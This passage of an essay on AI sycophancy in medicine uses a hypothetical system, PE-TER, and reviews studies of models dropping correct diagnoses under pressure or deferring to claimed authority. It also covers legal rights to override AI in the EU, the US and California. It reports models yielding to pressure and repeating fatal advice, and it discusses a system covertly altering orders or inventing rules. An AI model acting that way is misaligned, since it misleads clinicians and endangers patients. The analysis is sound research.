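Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user against the evidence. It differs from justified revision, in which the model changes its output because the user has supplied evidence. Suppose PE-TER were a language model that Dr Parker could talk to.

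In one conversation, PE-TER recommends the full dose. Dr Parker replies that an ultrasound an hour earlier found no clot in the legs, and that the patient's old bleed required a transfusion. Neither fact was in the record. PE-TER changes its recommendation to monitoring and gives the two facts as its reasons.

In another conversation, Dr Parker says only that she disagrees. PE-TER asks what she has seen that isn't in the record. She replies that she has treated clots for twenty years, and then that she is quite certain. A sycophantic system would apologise and recommend monitoring instead. A better reply would be that the full dose still looks preferable because of the risk of another clot, that she has given no new information about that risk, and that the decision is hers.

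An expert's bare opinion is still evidence, as the doctor's reading was in the earlier example of a disputed scan, but repeating it adds no new evidence. If PE-TER adjusts its estimate to fit Dr Parker's opinion, she may mistake the result for independent confirmation. PE-TER should therefore adjust its estimate in response to the facts she provides, not to her opinion, and leave her to combine that estimate with her own judgment.

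### How often models give way

In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic changed their answers under pressure. The models diagnosed 897 published cases and answered 1,000 questions about research abstracts with yes, no or maybe. Another model, o4-mini, then wrote four objections to each answer, in this order: mild confusion, a restated objection, a personal anecdote, and doubts about the AI's credibility. It also judged whether the answer had changed.

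The table gives the share of answers that had changed.

| Model | Diagnoses, after one objection | Diagnoses, after four | Yes/no/maybe answers, after four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.1% | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.9% | 8.1% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8% | 18.7% | 50.3% |
| o3-mini | 1.7% | 14.7% | 87.9% |
| o4-mini | 6.6% | 16.2% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 7.0% | 16.7% | 82.6% |
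| GPT-4.1 | 15.7% | 51.2% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 61.4% | 92.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.9% | 83.9% | 84.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.8% | 95.3% | 85.7% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that all the models gave way more easily on the yes/no/maybe questions, but their figures show the opposite for Haiku 4.5. They ran the Claude models without extended thinking and limited replies to 300 tokens, which may have made those models look worse. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced o4-mini as judge, every model was scored as giving way less, but the ranking of the three developers stayed the same.

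A bigger problem is that Kim and colleagues count every change of answer as sycophancy, even a change from wrong to right. For the yes/no/maybe questions, they did report right and wrong first answers separately. GPT-5 dropped 88.4% of its right answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one. Wrong answers may have survived more often because many were already "maybe", which the models tended to settle on and which is easy to maintain under pressure.

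All ten models are now old. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), which tested how models respond to patients with mistaken beliefs, reports the least sycophancy in two recent models, GPT 5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. It also found that models often switched to a third diagnosis, neither their own nor the patient's, so the pressure had changed their answers without persuading them. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that larger models resisted pressure much better than small ones, though GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 still gave way occasionally.

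### Good and bad steering by clinicians

The objections in Kim and colleagues' experiment could have come from anyone. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied input from doctors. They took 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and tested eight models in 21 configurations, with 20 runs per case in each of three conditions:

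- The model received only the case.
- It also received an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one, and the expert's next steps.
- It received the same list without the right diagnosis, and with next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest.

The instructions told the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the doctor.

The expert's input raised the share of runs in which the model listed the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and the gain was significant in all 21 configurations. The misleading input lowered that share by 5.4 points on average. The loss was significant in 14 configurations and reached 29.8 points for GPT-4o. The two averages are not a fair comparison of how much good input helps and bad input hurts. The expert's list contained the answer, so a model could gain by copying it, while the misleading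 list left the answer out but did not argue against it.

The models also repeated dangerous advice. Of the misleading next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one run, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11%.

Lopez and colleagues checked for similar effects using diagnoses that real clinicians had written for *From Tool to Teammate*. When GPT-4o was given a clinician's list, its own list shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's in 79.4% of runs, up from 8.3% without it. A clinician reading GPT-4o's list could not have told how much of it came from her own.

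### Why the same openness does both

In another experiment, Lopez and colleagues had the model choose a diagnosis, then showed it a doctor's argument against that choice. The argument supported the right diagnosis if the model was wrong, and a plausible wrong one if the model was right.

A model that doesn't know the correct diagnosis can judge an argument only by whether it is coherent and fits the case, and a good argument for a wrong diagnosis does well on both. Making a model more willing to accept arguments therefore tends to increase both good and bad changes. GPT-5 without reasoning corrected 86.4% of its wrong diagnoses and abandoned 45.7% of its right ones. With more reasoning, the figures fell to 26.3% and 6.2%. GPT-4o changed its diagnosis almost every time, correcting 100% of its wrong diagnoses and abandoning 97% of its right ones.

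The better behaviour depends on who is arguing with the model. The table applies these rates to 100 disputes in which either the model or the doctor is right at the start, assuming the rates are the same for better and worse doctors.

| Model | Right at the end, if the model starts right in 30 | If it starts right in 60 | If it starts right in 90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 71 | 42 | 13 |
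| GPT-5 without reasoning | 77 | 67 | 58 |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning | 47 | 67 | 87 |

GPT-4o ends up almost exactly as accurate as the doctor, so consulting it adds nothing. The two versions of GPT-5 do equally well in the middle column, but the open version does far better with a doctor who is usually right, and the stubborn version does far better with one who is usually wrong. A hospital therefore can't choose sensibly between them based on the model's accuracy alone.

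Developers could avoid this trade-off by making models better at checking arguments, so that they make more good changes without making more bad ones. Surprisingly, some models were more likely to abandon a right diagnosis when the doctor gave no reasons for the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 73.9% of runs when the doctor merely asserted the wrong diagnosis, and in 42.9% when the doctor gave reasons for it. Lopez and colleagues suggest that reasons may have prompted the model to examine the claim more critically, but they did not test this.

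A cheaper option for hospitals is to record the model's assessment before the doctor enters hers. Another is to have doctors state their uncertainty. When Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the doctor was not confident in her reasoning, GPT-5 recovered the accuracy it had lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. However, a doctor who is confident but mistaken would not add such a statement.

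### Claimed authority

Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested whether a senior doctor's endorsement makes models more likely to accept false medical claims. The claims came from altered hospital discharge notes, Reddit posts and scenarios written by physicians. The study appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, and Mount Sinai announced it in *Can Medical AI Lie?* *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, but Mount Sinai reports nine models and over a million prompts.

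The models accepted about 32% of the false claims when the wording was neutral, according to Science-Based Medicine, and 34.6% when it included an appeal to authority, according to Medical Brief. The difference is less than three percentage points, and the appeal to authority may not account for all of it. In the examples that Science-Based Medicine prints, the neutral prompt is a request to look for incorrect information, whereas the other contains a senior clinician's endorsement and a question about whether the statement is correct. That question may make agreement more likely regardless of who endorses the claim.

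The setting made a much larger difference. *Medical False Statements* (Dennstädt) reports that models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes and 8.9% of those from Reddit. Formal medical language may partly explain the gap, but the claims also differed, and the models' training data probably included popular health myths along with corrections of them.

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect of rank in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*. They used 308 exam-style questions and changed only the title of the person who proposed an answer. When that answer differed from Claude Sonnet 5's own, the model adopted it 3.5% of the time when it came from a medical student and 14.4% when it came from a specialist.

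Some difference of this kind is reasonable, because specialists are right more often than students. But when the student proposed the correct answer, Sonnet 5's accuracy was 4.2 points lower than with no suggestion. This drop is hard to defend, since a student's opinion is at worst weak evidence for an answer.

Zhu and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was wrong and proposed another answer, with or without a senior title and supporting reasons. The reasons mattered far more than the title. GPT-4o itself had fabricated the reasons for the wrong answers.

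| What came with the proposed answer | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| Senior title | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| Reasons | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| Both | 38.7% | 97.8% |

GPT-4o distinguished good reasons from bad ones, but not well enough for a doctor to rely on. It also changed some answers when it was given no reasons at all. When Zhu and colleagues repeated ten times that they disagreed, without saying why, GPT-4o changed 22.7% of its right answers at some point, though it returned to many of them.

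When three doctors unanimously proposed a wrong answer, GPT-4o abandoned 22% of its right answers, but only 0.7% when the message added that the current guideline supported the model's answer. GPT-4o could not check the guideline, so a false claim about one might have had the same effect. A hospital system should therefore look up the guideline itself.

The effect of rank extends beyond medicine. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 open models on medical, legal and mathematical questions. On law exams, Gemma-3-12B was right 46% of the time without help. A wrong suggestion from an undergraduate law student lowered its accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, and the same suggestion from a senior legal counsel lowered it by 39.7.

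Mammen and colleagues found it notable that models were most easily swayed in mathematics, the most objective of the three subjects. However, they read each answer directly from the model's probabilities for the options, without letting it work through the problem. Most models answered only about 20% to 35% of the mathematics questions correctly, and guessing among the five options would give 20%. It is reasonable for a model this close to guessing to defer to a professor, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a mathematician works with a current model that can write out and check a proof.

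### What developers' rules require

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The February 2025 version rejects automatic agreement and allows a model to "politely push back" when a request runs counter to the user's best interests. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists other rules in the Spec, including not lying, expressing uncertainty and highlighting "possible misalignments", which covers cases where a user's plan seems to conflict with their own goals.

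The rule against sycophancy has user-level authority, below a developer's instructions. A company that builds a product for hospitals could therefore, in principle, tell the model to go along with the doctors who use it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that public clarity about how models behave matters for fairness and safety. The same reasons would support telling the doctors about the instruction.

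Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to act as a conscientious professional would. This includes giving honest opinions and pointing out when a plan seems mistaken, while respecting the final decision of the person in charge. The constitution also allows Claude more latitude with a question about maximum drug doses if there is good evidence that the user is a doctor, but warns that people may pose as doctors.

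That guidance concerns what to tell a doctor, not whether a doctor's title should change a diagnosis. Who is asking affects whether it is safe to share a dose limit, but it doesn't affect whether a patient has a clot.

Published rules are also weak evidence of how a system will behave. OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy months before it released GPT-5, but GPT-5 still abandoned most of its correct answers in Kim and colleagues' yes/no/maybe test.

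### Candour without pressure

PE-TER should be candid with Dr Parker because she has to answer for the decision and needs to know the considerations against it. If PE-TER's assessment still favours the full dose but it displays agreement, she will think that two assessments support monitoring when only one does. She may then skip a test or tell the patient that the system agrees with her. A colleague who feigned agreement to avoid an argument would wrong her, and the people who design PE-TER to do the same also wrong her.

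The objection to holding a position is that busy professionals also have a claim not to be worn down. Each warning takes time to read, and visits with AI Consult took longer than visits without it. Clinicians who get too many warnings learn to dismiss them, including the important ones. Dissent can also become pressure, because a model can keep repeating its case when a junior doctor on a night shift is too tired to keep arguing. Lopez and colleagues note that arguments written by language models are persuasive, and that confident but wrong ones could anchor a doctor's thinking, especially a trainee's.

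This is a good objection to repeating a disagreement, but not to stating it. PE-TER can state its disagreement once, with its main reason and what would change the recommendation, and leave the details for Dr Parker to open if she wants them. It should raise the matter again only if something changes, such as a rise in the patient's heart rate or a new scan. The statement should be more prominent when the possible harm is greater, so PE-TER should interrupt for a tenfold overdose but not for a choice between two defensible treatments.

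Once Dr Parker has chosen monitoring, PE-TER should help her by drafting the follow-up plan and listing the symptoms that should bring the patient back. PE-TER can state its disagreement and still leave the decision with her, but it would take part of that decision away if it delayed her order, changed the dose or left a weak point in the plan. Doing so covertly would be worse, because she could not correct it. A hospital may still require a second signature on certain orders, a rule that doctors can know about in advance and challenge. PE-TER should not invent such a rule during a case.

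If the patient understands both risks and prefers monitoring, PE-TER may have nothing left to disagree with and no reason to repeat its recommendation, even if its estimate of the chance of another clot is correct.

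## Legal duties to explain and the right to override

PE-TER may leave the decision to Dr Parker, but this won't help her much if her hospital disciplines her for making it. People use "right to override" for three different things:

- permission to depart from a system's output
- a practical means of doing so, such as enough time and software that accepts a different order
- protection from punishment for having done so.

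Suppose the hospital allows doctors to reject PE-TER's recommendations, but the ordering screen defaults to the full dose and only a pharmacist can change it. Dr Parker then has permission to override the recommendation but no means of doing so herself. If she can change the order but every override lowers her annual rating, she still lacks protection from being penalised for using her judgment.

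Duties to explain also differ in who can claim an explanation. Many laws require one for either the professional or the person affected by the decision, but not both.

### Pressure to follow the system

In June 2023, the *Wall Street Journal* described how Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, responded to a computer alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She was sure the alert was wrong because her patient had leukaemia, which can produce similar blood results. Hospital rules required nurses to follow a protocol after such an alert. Beebe could override it with a doctor's approval, but she said she would face discipline if she was wrong, so she drew the patient's blood.

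The same article reported a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by National Nurses United, a union, in which 24% said that an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% could override the system, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, and the question covered staffing as well as care, so the figures are a poor guide to how common the problem is. They do suggest that many of the nurses who encounter it lack permission to override the system.

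The most serious allegations concern the insurer UnitedHealth. In a class action filed in November 2023, patients' families allege that it used a tool called nH Predict to cut off payment for older people's care in nursing homes and rehabilitation centres. The tool predicts how long a patient will need such care. The families also allege that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. STAT, a health news outlet, reported that managers had set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length.

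UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide. In February 2025, a federal judge let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed and dismissed the others. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

If they are true, the employees had very little freedom. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to an average instead, an employee who approved extra days for one patient would have had to approve fewer for others.

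Pressure to follow a system can also be good for patients. Penda's managers coached clinicians on AI Consult's red warnings, which were mostly sound. Clinicians coached this way can still reject a warning for a good reason, whereas a 1% target penalises good and bad departures equally.

### European duties towards the professional

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. Dr Parker's hospital would be a deployer. PE-TER would normally count as high-risk, because it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess before sale.

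Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Dr Parker could use this last item to see how well PE-TER does with patients like hers. But providers have to describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable", so a system without such features may still comply. The instructions go to the hospital, and Article 13 gives Dr Parker no right to see them.

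Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This implies that they may override the system, because overseers who are not allowed to reject an output have no real authority over it.

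Neither article protects anyone from punishment. A doctor could argue that a hospital that disciplines her for overriding the system never gave her real authority, but she would have to persuade a court. Article 87 applies EU whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the Act. That would help a doctor who reports that her hospital has disabled the override function, but not one who only overrides the system.

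The hospital also chooses the overseers. If it picks a radiology manager, Dr Parker could use PE-TER every night without being someone Article 14 covers.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This resembles Kempt and Nagel's second-opinion rule, but it applies to every match, not only disputed ones.

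These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and tools that help judges apply the law. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, so doctors in the EU who use these devices can't rely on the Act's right to override until then.

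### European duties towards the affected person

Article 86 gives people the right to have the deployer explain, clearly and meaningfully, the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It extends to decisions that a human made with a system's help, so a bank could not avoid explaining a refusal by having a loan officer sign it.

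However, the right covers only the uses listed in Annex III. These include triaging emergency patients, but a system that recommends a treatment usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, not under Annex III. Dr Parker's patient would therefore have no claim under Article 86. Ordinary medical law would still require Dr Parker to discuss the risks and alternatives, but perhaps not to mention PE-TER.

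Article 86 is outside the chapter with the postponed duties, so it still appears to apply from the original date of August 2026. But the right it grants depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in that chapter, and it is hard to see how anyone could use the right before the definition applies.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Where an exception allows such a decision, they can usually contest the result, give their own view and demand that a human intervene. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

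Because of the word "solely", a person may have less right to information about the software when a professional really makes the decision than when the software decides alone. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held in the SCHUFA case that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 therefore still covers a customer whose loan officer approves whatever the score suggests. It probably wouldn't cover Dr Parker's patient, because Dr Parker examines the patient and weighs the alternatives.

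In February 2025, the Court ruled on what the information must contain (Case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit insufficient. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

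The ruling seems to require faithfulness, since an explanation that sounds sensible but misdescribes the calculation would not cover what the company "actually applied". It also favours counterfactuals but lets a company choose the most convenient one, which is the danger Goethals and colleagues describe.

### The American exemption for advice a professional can check

US federal law encourages developers to explain their systems to professionals by offering them an exemption from device regulation. Congress created it in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the regulator's current interpretation. Software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions:

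1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

PE-TER fails the first condition because it analyses CT scans, so the FDA would regulate it as a device no matter how good the explanations of its results were. A system that used only written records might be exempt.

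The January 2026 guidance loosened the FDA's approach to software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022, the agency said that the exemption covered software offering a professional several options, but generally not software giving one specific recommendation. The agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. This change would not apply to a version of PE-TER that read only records, because at least two options are defensible in Dr Parker's case.

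If a justification counts as a "basis", the fourth condition is less demanding than it sounds, because a doctor could review a cited guideline without learning what produced the recommendation. An opportunity to review the basis is also weak evidence that she will not rely on the software. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists were no less likely to follow wrong advice when it came with step-by-step reasoning than when it came as a bare diagnosis.

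The exemption also doesn't give the doctor a right to an explanation or a right to override the product. A developer can still sell an unexplained product by taking it through device regulation, and the doctor's employer can still require her to follow its recommendations.

### California's two new laws

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills about AI in health care and vetoed two others.

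AB 1979 requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever a decision-support system informs a patient's care, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). It also bars them from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals.

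The law permits professionals to override the system, and "reasonable steps" should cover some of the means of doing so. A hospital whose ordering screen accepted only PE-TER's recommendation would probably be in breach. The law does not ban retaliation. A nurse whose hospital punishes her for exercising her judgment might argue that she has not kept her ability to exercise it, but no court has had time to consider this argument.

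AB 1979 creates no duty to explain an output to anyone. An earlier version would have required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on a system's output, but the final law does not. The California Hospital Association moved to a neutral position after the amendments (*AB 1979*, 2026).

According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), Assemblymember Mia Bonta, the bill's author, cited the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues on biased models in support of the bill. The clinicians in that experiment became less accurate even though they were free to reject the models' ratings. The experiment is therefore a good argument for testing systems before hospitals buy them, but a weaker one for a law that preserves clinicians' freedom to reject the ratings.

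SB 503, the other bill that Newsom signed, addresses part of that problem. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), it requires developers and deployers to identify, document and reduce certain risks of biased results, and it requires deployers to keep monitoring for them. This should make some bad recommendations rarer, but it gives clinicians no new rights when they receive one.

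Newsom also signed a law that bars lawyers from fully handing over core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI, according to the summary in Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). It requires lawyers to use their own judgment but, as summarised, does not protect a junior lawyer whose firm objects when she does.

### AB 2575 and the reasons for the veto

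AB 2575 would have provided the missing protection. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), the bill's author, Assemblymember Liz Ortega, asserts that employers pressure health workers to defer to systems that may be opaque or wrong. Her statement cites no study of how often this happens.

The bill began with a duty to explain. The April 2026 version would have required hospitals to tell staff about a system's intended patients, inputs, training data, validation and known risks at least 90 days before first using it. Affected patients were to get the information too. Ortega first agreed to drop the duty to patients. Under a later version, recorded in the digests in CalMatters (2026), hospitals would have had to supply the information only when staff asked for it. Legislators then removed the duty altogether before passing the bill in August.

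GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces the final text of the bill, which declared that workers providing direct patient care should be free to use their professional judgment. The bill would have barred employers from retaliating against workers "based solely on" their overriding a system's output or relying on it. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow written procedures, except procedures that required them to defer to the system. They could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws and could have issued citations or sued the employer. A separate clause would have stopped developers and hospitals from using a worker's failure to override as a complete defence in court.

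The word "solely" would have weakened this protection, because a hospital that disciplined Dr Parker for an override and for late paperwork could have said that the override was not its only reason. But the protection for reliance was valuable, because a nurse who follows a system that her hospital told her to use should not be disciplined just because the system was wrong.

#### Supporters and opponents

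The California Nurses Association and the California Labor Federation sponsored the bill. The nurses argued that state law did little to ensure transparency, protect professional judgment or make anyone accountable when these systems contribute to harm. The labor federation added that clinicians can't fully evaluate a tool without knowing what data it relies on and where it is weak. Health Access California and Oakland Privacy also supported the bill.

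The bill's opponents in April included the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, along with hospitals, technology companies and the state chamber of commerce. Although the bill was meant to protect clinical judgment, many doctors run practices and would have had to comply with it. The opponents' coalition objected that the bill would cover basic medication alerts and well-established scoring tools, and that its disclosure rules would take up time clinicians need for patients.

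TechNet and two other groups objected to a ban on technology that replaces professional judgment. They pointed out that software for detecting tumours has already replaced some of a radiologist's judgment, with great benefit. This was a good objection, and Ortega removed the ban. She also narrowed the definition of covered systems. The disclosure duty was gone too, so most of the April objections no longer applied to the bill that reached Newsom.

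Hospitals still opposed the bill. The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575* says the bill would have prohibited a hospital from acting against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". This is an overstatement, because a hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for falling below the standard of care, if that was its real reason and not a pretext for punishing the override.

#### The veto message

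According to Nonalgorithmic, Newsom objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. He did not discuss the liability clause in his message.

The bill's drafters had tried to deal with this problem. The final text did not require the Commissioner to determine whether a worker had met the standard of care, and a finding of retaliation would not have settled a malpractice case or a licensing dispute.

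In practice, the Commissioner may not have been able to avoid clinical questions. Suppose Dr Parker chooses monitoring, the patient has a second clot, and the hospital suspends her. The hospital says monitoring was negligent, but she says it suspended her for overriding PE-TER. If monitoring was plainly reasonable, the hospital's reason looks like a pretext, but someone would have to make the clinical judgment that it was reasonable.

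The Commissioner could also test the hospital's reason by looking at how it treated other doctors who chose monitoring for similar patients when PE-TER had recommended monitoring too. If it suspended none of them after a second clot, the override was probably the real reason. Employment agencies regularly make such comparisons, which require staff records more than medical expertise. A hospital may not have enough similar cases, so Newsom had a point, but a duty to consult the medical board would have addressed his concern and been less drastic than a veto.

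In a statement carried by Targeted News Service, National Nurses United called the veto "a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI. The veto did not change the powers hospitals already had. California law protects health workers who complain about unsafe care, although an override is not a complaint. Another law that Newsom signed the same day stops employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. A hospital therefore cannot suspend a nurse for too many overrides based on software alone, but a manager who reads the software's report could still decide to do so.

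#### The bill on mental health care

SB 903 would have restricted AI in mental health treatment. According to *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026), the bill would have required a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice. Software could have scored a questionnaire about a patient's symptoms, but interpreting the score would have required professional judgment.

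Nonalgorithmic reports that Newsom considered the restrictions too broad, partly because they would have required direct approval of routine screening results, and that he invited further work on the issue. SB 903 would have created more of a duty to review than a right to override. Such a duty can make professional judgment worse if therapists have to approve so much that they stop reading what they approve.

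### The federal Right to Override Act

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced a stronger federal bill, S. 2997, in October 2025. U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025) would apply to hospitals, insurers and others that employ or engage health professionals and use decision-support systems. Each would have to:

- adopt a policy that lets professionals override an output in good time when they judge this appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law
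- tell professionals about the system and their ability to override it
- train them to use it, including when and how to override it, how its developers built it, and where it may be biased
- set up a committee, with at least as many ordinary staff as managers, that meets every quarter to review the policy
- consider the committee's findings and other feedback from staff, including reports of outputs that professionals often have to override.

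The policy would also have to limit the sharing of data about individuals' overrides.

Employers could not take "adverse employment action" against a professional for overriding an output as these rules allow. The bill's definition covers a worse schedule, a poor performance review or the loss of the right to admit patients to a hospital. The Secretary of Labor could impose penalties of up to $76,987 for a violation and $769,870 for a repeated one.

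Of the laws and bills considered here, only S. 2997 would provide permission, means and protection together. The table shows what each gives the professional and who can expect an explanation.

| Law or bill | Permission | Means | Protection | Explanation owed to | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | For assigned overseers | Yes | No | The deployer | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
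| EU AI Act, Article 86 | No | No | No | The affected person, for Annex III uses | Timing unclear |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | No | No | No | The affected person | In force |
| US device exemption | No | No | No | The professional, if the developer wants the exemption | In force |
| AB 1979 | Yes | In part | No | Nobody | Signed |
| SB 503 | No | No | No | Nobody | Signed |
| AB 2575 | Yes | No | Yes | Nobody, in the final text | Vetoed |
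| SB 903 | To review AI advice | No | No | Nobody | Vetoed |
| S. 2997 | Yes | Yes | Yes | The professional, through general training | Introduced |

Dr Parker would learn about PE-TER's development and limits from the training in S. 2997, but not why it recommended the full dose for this patient. The bill also does not require the hospital to let her rerun a case.

Its protection against punishment is broader than California's would have been, because it does not require the override to be the employer's sole reason. The hospitals' objection to AB 2575 is also more serious here. An override qualifies if it is appropriate "in the judgment of the health care professional", so a hospital could find it hard to discipline a doctor who sincerely but repeatedly rejects good advice. The drafters could fix this by requiring the judgment to be reasonable. They could also copy California's protection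 for workers who rely on a system, which the federal ban on adverse employment action lacks.

The bill went to the Senate's health committee on the day it was introduced. Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

If Congress passed the bill, it would cover health professionals who decide for insurers whether a plan will pay for care. An insurer could not dismiss one of them for approving a longer stay than a tool like nH Predict had projected. But the insurer might still set a target for the average length of stay without mentioning the tool, which would put employees under much the same pressure even if they had not overridden the tool.

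## Who answers for the decision after a disagreement

The rules on overriding govern how an employer may treat Dr Parker. If her patient comes to harm, the family may also want an explanation, colleagues may think less of her, and a lawyer may ask for money.

Someone is answerable for a decision if others can ask her for the reasons behind it and expect her to have them. Blaming her means judging that she acted badly, given what she knew and could control at the time. Liability is a legal obligation to pay for harm or otherwise remedy it.

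A person or institution can be answerable, blameworthy or liable for a decision without being all three. A hospital can be liable for a nurse's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong, because the law makes employers pay for their employees' negligence. A surgeon who operates drunk deserves blame even if the patient recovers, but there may be no harm to compensate. A doctor whose patient dies after a sound decision is answerable for that decision but not blameworthy or liable.

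### Four outcomes in Dr Parker's case

Dr Parker can follow PE-TER or override it, and its recommendation can be right or wrong. The patient's outcome is seldom enough to tell whether the recommendation was right, because a patient may bleed on the drugs even when they were the better choice. But suppose strong evidence appears a year later about which treatment was better for patients like this one.

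If Dr Parker followed PE-TER and the full dose was right, nobody has wronged the patient, even if the patient bled afterwards. She still owes an explanation of why she gave the drugs to someone who had bled before. If she gave in only because she was too tired to argue, she deserves some blame, but nobody owes compensation.

If Dr Parker followed PE-TER and the full dose was wrong, responsibility depends largely on why PE-TER recommended it. A developer that knew its system ignored earlier bleeding and did not disclose this bears the most responsibility to the patient. A hospital that gave Dr Parker four minutes per patient bears some too. Her own share depends on what she could have noticed. Amelie Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, discusses a similar case under English law, in which a doctor stops investigating because a tool has failed to flag a brain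 tumour. If a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, recommends the tool, a doctor who relies on it is at first sight acting reasonably. The doctor's position is weaker if she used the tool on patients it was not designed for or ignored contrary evidence. Dr Parker knew about the old bleed, so she would have to explain why she set it aside.

If Dr Parker overrode PE-TER and the full dose was right, the patient may have a second clot that the drugs would have prevented. English courts do not find a doctor negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did (the *Bolam* test) and that opinion withstands logical scrutiny (*Bolitho*). Dr Parker would have a good defence if she had first checked the leg veins for clots, and a weaker one if she had not. Berz argues that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations. In her view, such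 a duty could arise only for a tool that is lawfully in use, is backed by a body like NICE, and gives reasons a clinician can interpret. A doctor who departed from such a tool would need a clinical explanation, not just unease about algorithms.

If the doctor overrode PE-TER and the full dose it recommended was wrong, she spared the patient a needless risk, and probably nobody will ask who was responsible. Somebody should, because another doctor may get the same recommendation. The doctor who overrode it ought to report the case, and the developer ought to find out whether PE-TER regularly makes this mistake with patients who have bled before.

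Dr Parker's decision to monitor is the same whether PE-TER later proves right or wrong, so she deserves the same praise or blame for it, although only a patient who came to harm can sue her.

### The responsibility gap

When a patient is harmed by an opaque system's mistake, it may seem unfair to hold anyone responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. Applied to medicine, the argument goes roughly like this:

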